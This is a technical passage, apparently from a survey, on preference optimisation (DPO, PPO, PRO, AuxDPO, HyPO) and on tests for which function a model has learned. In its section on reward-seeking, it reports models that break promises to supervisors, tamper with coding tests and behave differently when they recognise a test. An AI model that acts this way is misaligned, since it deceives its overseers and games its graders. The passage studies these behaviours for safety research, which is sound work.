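Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used with reward models. Their reference model produces responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never produces response 3. The only comparison prefers response 1 to response 2, so any policy that never produces response 2 minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces response 3 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. More generally, they prove that every policy PPO can reach from a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

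The reverse fails in their example because the reference model gives one response a probability of zero, which breaks the assumption that every response has a positive probability. If that probability were 0.10, a reward model that overrates response 3 could lead PPO to policy B. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safer for real language models, whose probabilities are never exactly zero.

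The experiments are better evidence. In a small one with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncompared responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset of preferences about safety and helpfulness:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
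|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| One round of DPO on newly sampled responses | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra fine-tuning made the reference model more like the preference data, and the rounds of new samples made the data more like the model. Both improved safety. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses also helped, raising the 71.8% to 80.8%.

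On competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. DPO had taught it to write meaningless snippets. But PPO had careful tuning, and on the easiest problems of another programming benchmark, APPS, a plain version of it cut the score from 38.6% to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% only after three changes to the method. These results come from 2024 methods and models that are now old, so the size of the gap between PPO and DPO may not carry over to newer ones.

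### The missing tie to the reference model

The DPO loss does not penalise policy B only because the comparisons leave out response 3. If annotators had compared random pairs from the reference model, 18% of the pairs would have included response 3 and one of the others. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) work out what the missing comparisons would contribute. They call the loss's failure to determine the absolute probabilities of the compared responses *likelihood underdetermination*.

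Let μ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let r_π(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the implicit reward. They prove that the average DPO loss over all pairs from μ has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\ln\pi(y)\big]\;+\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\pi(y_1)-r_\pi(y_2))\big)\Big].$$

Here s(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from μ, minus one half. The first term raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers the probability of those that usually lose. The second is a *regulariser*, in this case a penalty for departing from the reference model. It measures how far the policy's predicted preference for each pair is from one half.

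The proof needs only a little algebra. If p is the probability that y₁ wins, and a and b are the log-probabilities the policy gives to a win for y₁ and for y₂, the average for the pair is

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)(a-b)+\tfrac12(a+b).$$

For the logistic function σ, a − b is the difference between the two implicit rewards, which gives the first term. The second part, ½(a + b), does not involve p and becomes the regulariser.

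If μ can produce every response, the regulariser is zero only when all responses have the same implicit reward, which happens only when the policy equals the reference model. In practice, trainers estimate both terms from the labelled pairs, so the regulariser is zero whenever the two responses in each pair have equal implicit rewards. In the example, the policy (0.045, 0.045, 0.91) would incur no penalty, although it is very different from the reference model. The first term can't correct this, because the values of s(y) average to zero, so multiplying the probabilities of both labelled responses by the same number leaves it unchanged.

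The regulariser doesn't use labels, so nothing forces trainers to estimate it from labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues estimate only s(y) from the labels and apply the regulariser to all responses. If this new loss has a minimum π*, they prove that for some constant C,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\begin{cases}=C & \text{if } y \text{ has no labels, or } s(y)=0\\ >C & \text{if } y \text{ has labels and } s(y)>0\\ <C & \text{if } y \text{ has labels and } s(y)<0.\end{cases}$$

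Policy B breaks this rule because it multiplies the probability of response 3 by 9.1 and that of the preferred response by only 0.2. Policy A follows it, since it leaves the probability of response 3 unchanged and doubles that of the preferred response.

Applying the regulariser to every possible response would take far too long. The proposed method, PRO, therefore treats all unlabelled responses to a prompt as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. This takes almost no computation. A minimum exists if the regulariser has enough weight. At one particular weight, PRO is equivalent to DPO with labels added by coin toss for every pair that involves the hyper response.

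When they trained Pythia-6.9B with DPO, its responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while both stayed steady with PRO. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the best of several values of β for each method:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
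| PRO | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

The largest gain is on IFEval, the test of instruction-following.

PRO fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how the policy divides it among them. With only one unlabelled response, as in the example, fixing the total also fixes that response's probability. But a language model could write a vast number of unlabelled responses to any prompt, and they usually have almost all of the probability between them. Guo and colleagues reply that most of these responses start with tiny probabilities and remain unlikely even after a moderate increase. That limits the damage from any one strange response, but the policy could still shift probability towards a whole class of them, such as padded answers, without changing the total.

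### Why both probabilities fall

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often fall together. The loss allows this but does not require it. If the model in the example had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent would raise the score of response 1, lower that of response 2 by the same amount and leave that of response 3 unchanged. When the ratio reached 89, the policy would be about (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), which is even better than policy A. Real networks can reach a different policy because the same weights affect the scores of all the responses.

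Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They found it even when they trained models on one prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The displacement was harmless in other cases. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

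A toy model with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Let "Yes" be 1, "No" be −1 and "Never" be −2, and let the model multiply each number by a hidden value h before turning the results into probabilities. At h = 0, all three are equally likely. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" increases h, because the difference between their numbers, −1 − (−2) = 1, is positive. At h = 1, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", but the probability of "No" has fallen from 33% to 11%, while that of "Yes" has risen from 33% to 84%.

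In real models the vectors have many dimensions, but the cause is similar. The more alike the two responses are, the more their shared parts cancel out, and the remainder can point towards something quite different. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity by summing the model's hidden vectors over each response. Their score is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They used it to identify the pairs that caused most of the displacement in ordinary preference datasets.

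Displacement can undo safety training. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute the fall to the gradients of the loss. The loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred one's, by a factor equal to their ratio. At policy A, a small change in the probability of response 2 has 89 times the effect of an equal change in response 1. They argue that DPO therefore mainly suppresses rejected responses. However, the factor of 89 applies to changes in probability, and the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities. When each response has its own score, the preferred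 response's probability rises steadily, so the explanation still needs shared weights. In their toy network, the probability of the preferred responses rose, then fell as probability moved to responses outside the data. The effect was mildest when the model already gave both compared responses fairly often.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves for a linear model that a fall in both probabilities can also be what the trainer wants. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and score 1, 2 and 3 on some feature. Annotators prefer the second to the first, so training puts a positive weight on the feature. With a weight of 1, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared responses are now less likely, and the third, which nobody compared, is more likely. The model has generalised well if the feature is quality, but if it is length, the model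 has learned to pad its answers.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail when the data cover every response and the trainer finds the exact minimum of the loss. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows this for policies that cannot represent every distribution. A statistical model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data.

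In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of response 1 therefore always lowers that of response 2. If most of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards for those two differ by about 1, as their true rewards do. With β = 10, this gives θ ≈ 0.1 and probabilities of about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. Response 2, the best of the three, has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97.

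If most comparisons had been between responses 1 and 2, θ would have been negative and the average reward would have risen. The outcome depends on how often each pair occurs, even with unlimited data. Training an accurate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning would give a negative θ whatever the mix of pairs, because it would maximise the average reward over the available policies.

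The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to each labelled response's score during training, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty stops the extra numbers from absorbing the part it can express. In the example, this means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same extra number. The true rewards then split exactly:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\big)+\big(\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0\big).$$

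The policy fits the first part, which makes response 2 more likely.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained the model on other MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results show that AuxDPO can help, but not that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy, because AuxDPO's extra numbers also let the loss fall without much change to the policy, which could reduce overfitting.

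### Coverage and fresh samples

*Coverage* measures how well the training data represent the responses that a policy might produce. Song and colleagues take pairs sampled from the reference model and define *global coverage* as a limit on how much any policy could multiply a response's probability:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every policy } \pi,\text{ prompt } x\text{ and response } y.$$

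If the implicit rewards have an average squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε. For language models, C can be very large. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of about 10³⁰.

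Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model never gives the third, and the policy's implicit rewards for the first two are each 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, the combined probability of the first two is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes to the third, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. This counterexample is stronger than Xu and colleagues' version because the rewards are finite and nearly correct wherever there are data.

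Training with a separate reward model needs only *local coverage*, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward over the reference model. The guarantee can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which would allow a policy to always give a response that the reference model gives once in 485 million attempts.

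Enforcing the KL penalty requires *on-policy* samples, which are responses from the model in training, but these samples don't need labels. Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which combines the DPO loss on existing pairs with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. The penalty would distinguish policy A from policy B, whose KL divergences are 0.57 and 1.86. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. Its win rate was still below PPO's, so the KL penalty does not account for the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

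*Beyond RLHF* (2025) adds a KL penalty to a DPO-like loss for similar reasons. It assumes that annotators' choices depend directly on the target's probabilities, so a response with higher probability under the target is more likely to win. It proves that several training methods approach the target as the number of comparisons grows, with a better guarantee for an on-policy method than for the DPO-like one. These guarantees also depend on coverage. Even if each choice provides some information about the target, the comparisons must provide enough information about the responses the target is likely to produce.

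### DPO against reward-model training

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with reward-model training, assuming that both methods have unlimited data and reach the exact minimum of their losses. The result depends on whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the policy can express the best policy for that reward.

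| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reward-model training does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| No | No | The two tie if the reward model and policy can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

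They also consider online DPO, which repeatedly labels fresh samples from the policy. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still do worse than reward-model training, even with a carefully designed sampling method. When the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can do better.

The case in the second row of the table may be more common than the one in the third. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of its possible continuations. The best token therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities, so a simple reward can be hard to express as a policy.

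The same difference affects how much data each method needs. In one construction, the reward for a two-token response depends on only k of d features of the first token. Reward-model training can use this to reach an error of order √(k ln d / n) with n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 2,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.13 and 0.5. Because d/n shrinks faster as n grows, the bounds show an advantage for reward-model training only when data is limited, and no longer do so at n = 100,000.

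Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Reward-model training did better than DPO when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but gave reward-model training a weak reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit ones, and the gap was wider with fewer comparisons. The experiments were small, and the researchers imposed the limits they studied, so the results do not show which case applies to a large model.

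### What fresh samples leave to the reward model

If training reached policy B, fresh samples would quickly reveal it, since nine in ten would be response 3. A KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference model even if response 3 were excellent. Finding out whether it is excellent requires comparing it with another response, and in practice a reward model often makes that comparison.

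Fresh samples therefore shift the problem to errors in the reward model's labels. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will label padded samples as better, and each round of training will make padding more common. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, a learned reward model labelled the new responses. After four rounds, nearly every answer was safe, but the answers were less helpful than before preference training.

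DPO can also make a model worse when the preference labels are correct. Xu and colleagues sampled new programs for the APPS programming problems and labelled them using test cases. Where every sample failed, they used a known solution as the preferred response. On the easiest problems, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% before either method, 34.2% after DPO on these pairs, and 44.4% after PPO with the same tests.

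## How tests outside the training data reveal what was learned

When two functions fit the training data equally well, testing the model on an input where they disagree can show which one it has learned. Such an input is a *separating test*, and the Spanish tag in the language-tag experiments is an example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case from a video game. An agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin elsewhere in the level makes it possible to tell these two behaviours apart.

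More levels from the training distribution would not have helped, because their coins are at the right-hand end too. If two functions disagree on a small fraction p of the distribution, n fresh examples include at least one disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 100,000 and n is 10,000, that probability is about 10%. Even if a disagreement did appear, a single unexpected answer among 10,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

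### What one test can rule out

Take the curves y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which all fit the samples at 1, 2 and 3. If a model outputs 10 at x = 10, then c must be 0, and every other curve in the family is ruled out. But the curves

$$y=x+k\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-10)$$

pass the new test as well, for every k. With k = 1, the output at x = 11 is 731. A wrong answer at x = 10 would have shown that the model had not learned y = x, while a right one only shortens the list of alternatives.

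A test is more informative when each rule the model might have learned predicts a specific answer. In one test by Wen and colleagues, the answers to the example problems are 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction will answer 8, one that continues the pattern will answer 4, and any other answer suggests that the model is doing something else. Another of their questions asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is $0.10, but the correct answer is $0.05.

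A test with only two possible answers can easily miss a third function. In the bracket experiment, "())(" alone would not have distinguished the networks that counted brackets from those that only checked the first symbol, because both accept it. A network may also have learned neither of the candidate functions, as most did in the multiplication-table experiments.

### Stating a function and following it

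A simpler test is to ask the model what it has learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 and x/3 rounded down. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the inputs ran from −99 to 98. The training data never defined the functions. When the researchers asked for a definition in Python, the model often gave a correct one, though it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

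An informal follow-up in an online discussion of the paper tested whether models that stated a function correctly also computed it correctly outside the trained range. Across models and functions, the correlation between the two was only about 0.16. One model that had learned 1.75x was accurate from −100 to 100 but wrong below −100. The definitions it gave included 2x, 3.5x and 1.5x, which fit its outputs much worse than 1.75x did, so they did not describe what it was computing. Its errors looked more like calculation slips than the use of a different coefficient.

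The same gap appears in another of Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-3.5 learned the distances from an unnamed city to known cities at least 2,000 km away. It correctly named the city 56% of the time. Its estimates of the distances to other far-off cities were off by 283 km on average, but its estimates for nearby cities were worse, probably because it had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training data.

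*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found a closer connection in text games with hidden rules. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation between stating the rules and playing efficiently was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The 0.54 isn't directly comparable with the 0.16, which comes from fine-tuned copies of one model. The 0.54 comes from different models, and a stronger model is likely to be better at both stating rules and playing.

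A model may fail to generalise a rule even when the prompt supplies it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told the model to assume that they were, scan from left to right, and change its answer at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

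### Whether one test can stand for others

Researchers often report a single out-of-distribution test as evidence that a model has learned a task properly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked whether results on one such test carry over to others. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on the other one and six more. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for three of the models after training on SNLI:

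| Test | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (new examples) | image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| MNLI | ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| SciTail | science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.6% |
| RTE | general | 70.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| HANS | cases where simple shortcuts fail | 58.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | examples people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
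| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| PAWS | misleading paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% | 76.3% |

Someone who tested only on SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises best. PAWS would put it last, at chance.

Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through fine-tuning. Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so they removed that effect. For each test d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the score from the score on the training distribution. They then correlated what was left over:

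$$e_d(t)=s_d(t)-f_d\big(s_{\text{in}}(t)\big),\qquad \rho_{1,2}=\mathrm{corr}(e_1,e_2).$$

Here t is the point in training. A positive ρ means that when a model does unexpectedly well on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

The study found no general pattern in the correlations between tests. After training on MNLI, for example, the correlation between RTE and PAWS was −0.99 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, −0.93 for the 13-billion one, 0.29 for the 32-billion one and 0.56 for SmolLM. The extreme values may be unreliable, because the 13-billion model had barely learned the task, with 61% on MNLI itself, and neighbouring points in a training run resemble each other, which makes large correlations easy to get by chance. The study covers only one kind of task, but nothing in it supports using one test as a substitute for the rest.

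Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, seem to find the opposite. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the two rates nearly followed a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

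For example, if α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% on the trained subject correspond to 31%, 50% and 70% on the other subject. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line explained about 90% or more of the variation across all the models and most training settings. The slope could change, however, when only some layers were trained.

The two results are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues' line describes how behaviour elsewhere rises with behaviour on the trained subject, which is the part that Boglioni and colleagues removed. The line is less reliable for a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's behaviour from the other four, they explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophancy.

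Wen and colleagues likewise found that a checkpoint's results on different datasets for the same kind of test were usually only weakly correlated, though the correlations were stronger in larger models. Combining the tests was still of some practical use. They picked one checkpoint that did well on most of the tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

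### Two motives that coincide in training

Motives are harder to tell apart than arithmetic rules. A model trained with reinforcement learning may do what its users or developers want, or it may do whatever it expects to be rewarded by the *grader*, the process that scores its responses. Højmark and colleagues call the second motive *reward-seeking*. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

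Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, about what the grader and the user each prefer. A prompt could state that these preferences differ, but the model might not treat the statement as true. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so they contain no such behaviour for the models to imitate.

A test using only one invented preference would give an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports a similar inference in an early trial. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership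 must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of a copy's programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader likes them, users don't})-R(\text{users like them, grader doesn't}).$$

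A model scores 1 if it always follows the grader, −1 if it always follows users, and 0 if it ignores both. If exposure to so much text about comprehensions makes both copies use them more, the increase largely cancels out.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the gap was in favour of the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but the validation is still incomplete. A second check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to tamper with the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86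 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

The main experiment used checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise. This time the documents were about honesty:

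| What the documents describe | Promise broken, early checkpoint | Promise broken, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The 9% figure is more revealing, because the late checkpoint became honest when the grader rewarded honesty but not when only the leadership wanted it. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. On coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

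All the evidence for growth comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a gap of zero could mean that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents had too little effect. The gap only compares the parties in the documents, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could have more influence than the grader. Untested motives could therefore fit the results, just as extra polynomials can fit the same data points.

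### Asking models to predict their own generalisation

Tests that distinguish between candidate accounts of what a model learned depend on somebody thinking of the right candidates. A model that could predict the effects of its own training might help identify them. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or claiming to be sentient. They measured how each training run affected the other traits, then compared ways of predicting those effects.

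| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| Same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Same model with a system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Training on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

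The average effect of training on other traits was a far better predictor than either kind of forecast, even though it doesn't depend on which trait the model is learning. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average uses results from real training runs and the forecasters had none. But it suggests the forecasters missed that fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its pretrained version almost regardless of the trait, which reasoning about the trait alone would not predict.

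Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. They also point out that some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are related by definition, so not all of the effects count as out-of-distribution.

Training may improve a model's ability to predict how fine-tuning would change its answers. In a preliminary study, researchers showed a model examples of bad advice on one subject, such as careers, and asked it a question about another, such as finance. They trained it to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on the career advice had given. With 4 billion parameters, the model predicted answers on new subjects better than the same model without this training. It also beat a baseline of real answers shuffled between training subjects, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not beat that baseline. The researchers could not reproduce any surprising generalisation in models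 of up to 14 billion parameters, so they could not test the method in the cases where it would be most useful.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so a fair score has to compare the predictions with what the model does after the training. On one benchmark, self-reports improved, but so did a baseline that used the average behaviour of several models, because the training had made the model more typical.

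Other methods estimate before training how a dataset will affect a model, without relying on the model's descriptions of itself. In one case in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), such a method predicted a 23.2% rate of an unintended behaviour, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. This was a large underestimate, but searches of the data for suspicious keywords or meanings predicted 0%.

### When a test looks like a test

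A separating input must differ from the training data, and a model can sometimes tell from the difference that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they put the conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass a test for reward-seeking by siding with the user when it expects graders to reward that choice.

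The input can look ordinary, as long as the candidates disagree on it. Once fine-tuning had set the grader and the user against each other, the use of single or double quotation marks in a routine Python program was enough to show which of them the model was following. The artificial part is then in the training documents instead of the test, and Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models will notice it there too. Models can also wrongly infer that a grader is present, and might then respond to a real user's unusual request with the behaviour they reserve for tests.

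### No agreed distance between texts

If a model is trained on a function's values for inputs from −99 to 98, the input 1,000 is further outside the training range than 100. Texts have no similar scale for measuring how far they are from the training data. The question "What does this function compute?" is also unlike the number pairs in Treutlein and colleagues' training data, but we can't tell whether it is further from them than the input 1,000 is.

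One possible measure is the probability a language model assigns to a text. But a long or clumsily worded request can be improbable even if the task is familiar, and a Spanish language tag can be quite probable although the fine-tuning data never contained one. Another possible measure is the distance between activations, but this depends on the model and the layer, and in the work on emergent misalignment it predicted almost nothing about the effect of rewording a prompt.

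Researchers define "out-of-distribution" to suit the experiment. Boglioni and colleagues use it to mean another dataset, while Mukherjee and colleagues use it to mean any subject missing from the training data. By the second definition, cooking and cybersecurity are equally out-of-distribution for a model trained on medical advice. To test which of several candidate rules a model learned, researchers only need an input for which the rules predict different outputs, so they don't have to measure its distance from the training data. But a claim that a model is safe on everything "close to" its training data means little without a measure of distance.

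A model may behave the same way on data labelled out-of-distribution as it does on data like its training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic about legal questions, the models became about equally sycophantic about finance, security and sport, although these subjects were out-of-distribution by definition.

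## Ways to influence which function is learned

A separating test shows which function a model has learned, but only after training. Trainers who want a particular function can change the training examples, the prompts that accompany them, the starting weights, the loss, or the architecture. The attention mask that led small Transformers to learn a product of two bits is an example of a change to the architecture.

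### Training on ties

In the earlier example about why the sky is blue, the better answers were also longer. Suppose a reward model's score is w_q times quality plus w_ℓ times length, with length in units of 20 words. In every comparison, one extra point of quality came with one extra unit of length, so the data determine only the sum w_q + w_ℓ.

Now add a *tie*, a pair of responses of equal quality, one of them 80 words longer. The trainer labels each response as the winner half the time. The two scores differ by m = 4w_ℓ, and the average loss on the pair is

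$$\tfrac12\big[-\ln\sigma(m)-\ln\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This loss is lowest at m = 0, where it is 0.69. A score based only on length (w_ℓ = 1) has a loss of 2.02, and an even split between quality and length has a loss of 1.13. Minimising the loss on the tie therefore requires w_ℓ = 0, and since the other comparisons fix the sum of the two weights, all the weight goes to quality. An ordinary pair in which the better response is longer can't determine how the weight is divided, because the quality and length scores predict the same winner by the same margin.

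A pair in which the shorter response wins can also discourage a model from scoring by length, but somebody has to suspect length before looking for such pairs. A tie discourages reliance on any irrelevant feature that differs between the two responses, including features nobody has noticed. Too many wins for short responses could also teach the model to penalise length, whereas the loss on a tie is lowest when length has no effect.

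The paper that proposed tie training proves, for a simplified linear model, that DPO and reward-model training put weight on irrelevant features even with unlimited data. It also tests a small neural network on pairs where the correlation seen in training is reversed. The network's accuracy stayed at about 25% whether it was trained on 2,000 ordinary pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

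They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with the hotel's value.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
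| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two versions with ties used the same amount of data, so the difference between 77% and 87% comes from the kind of tie.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out which ties are worth using. If d is the difference between the two responses' irrelevant features, the gradient of the tie's loss is

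$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac m2\Big)\,d .$$

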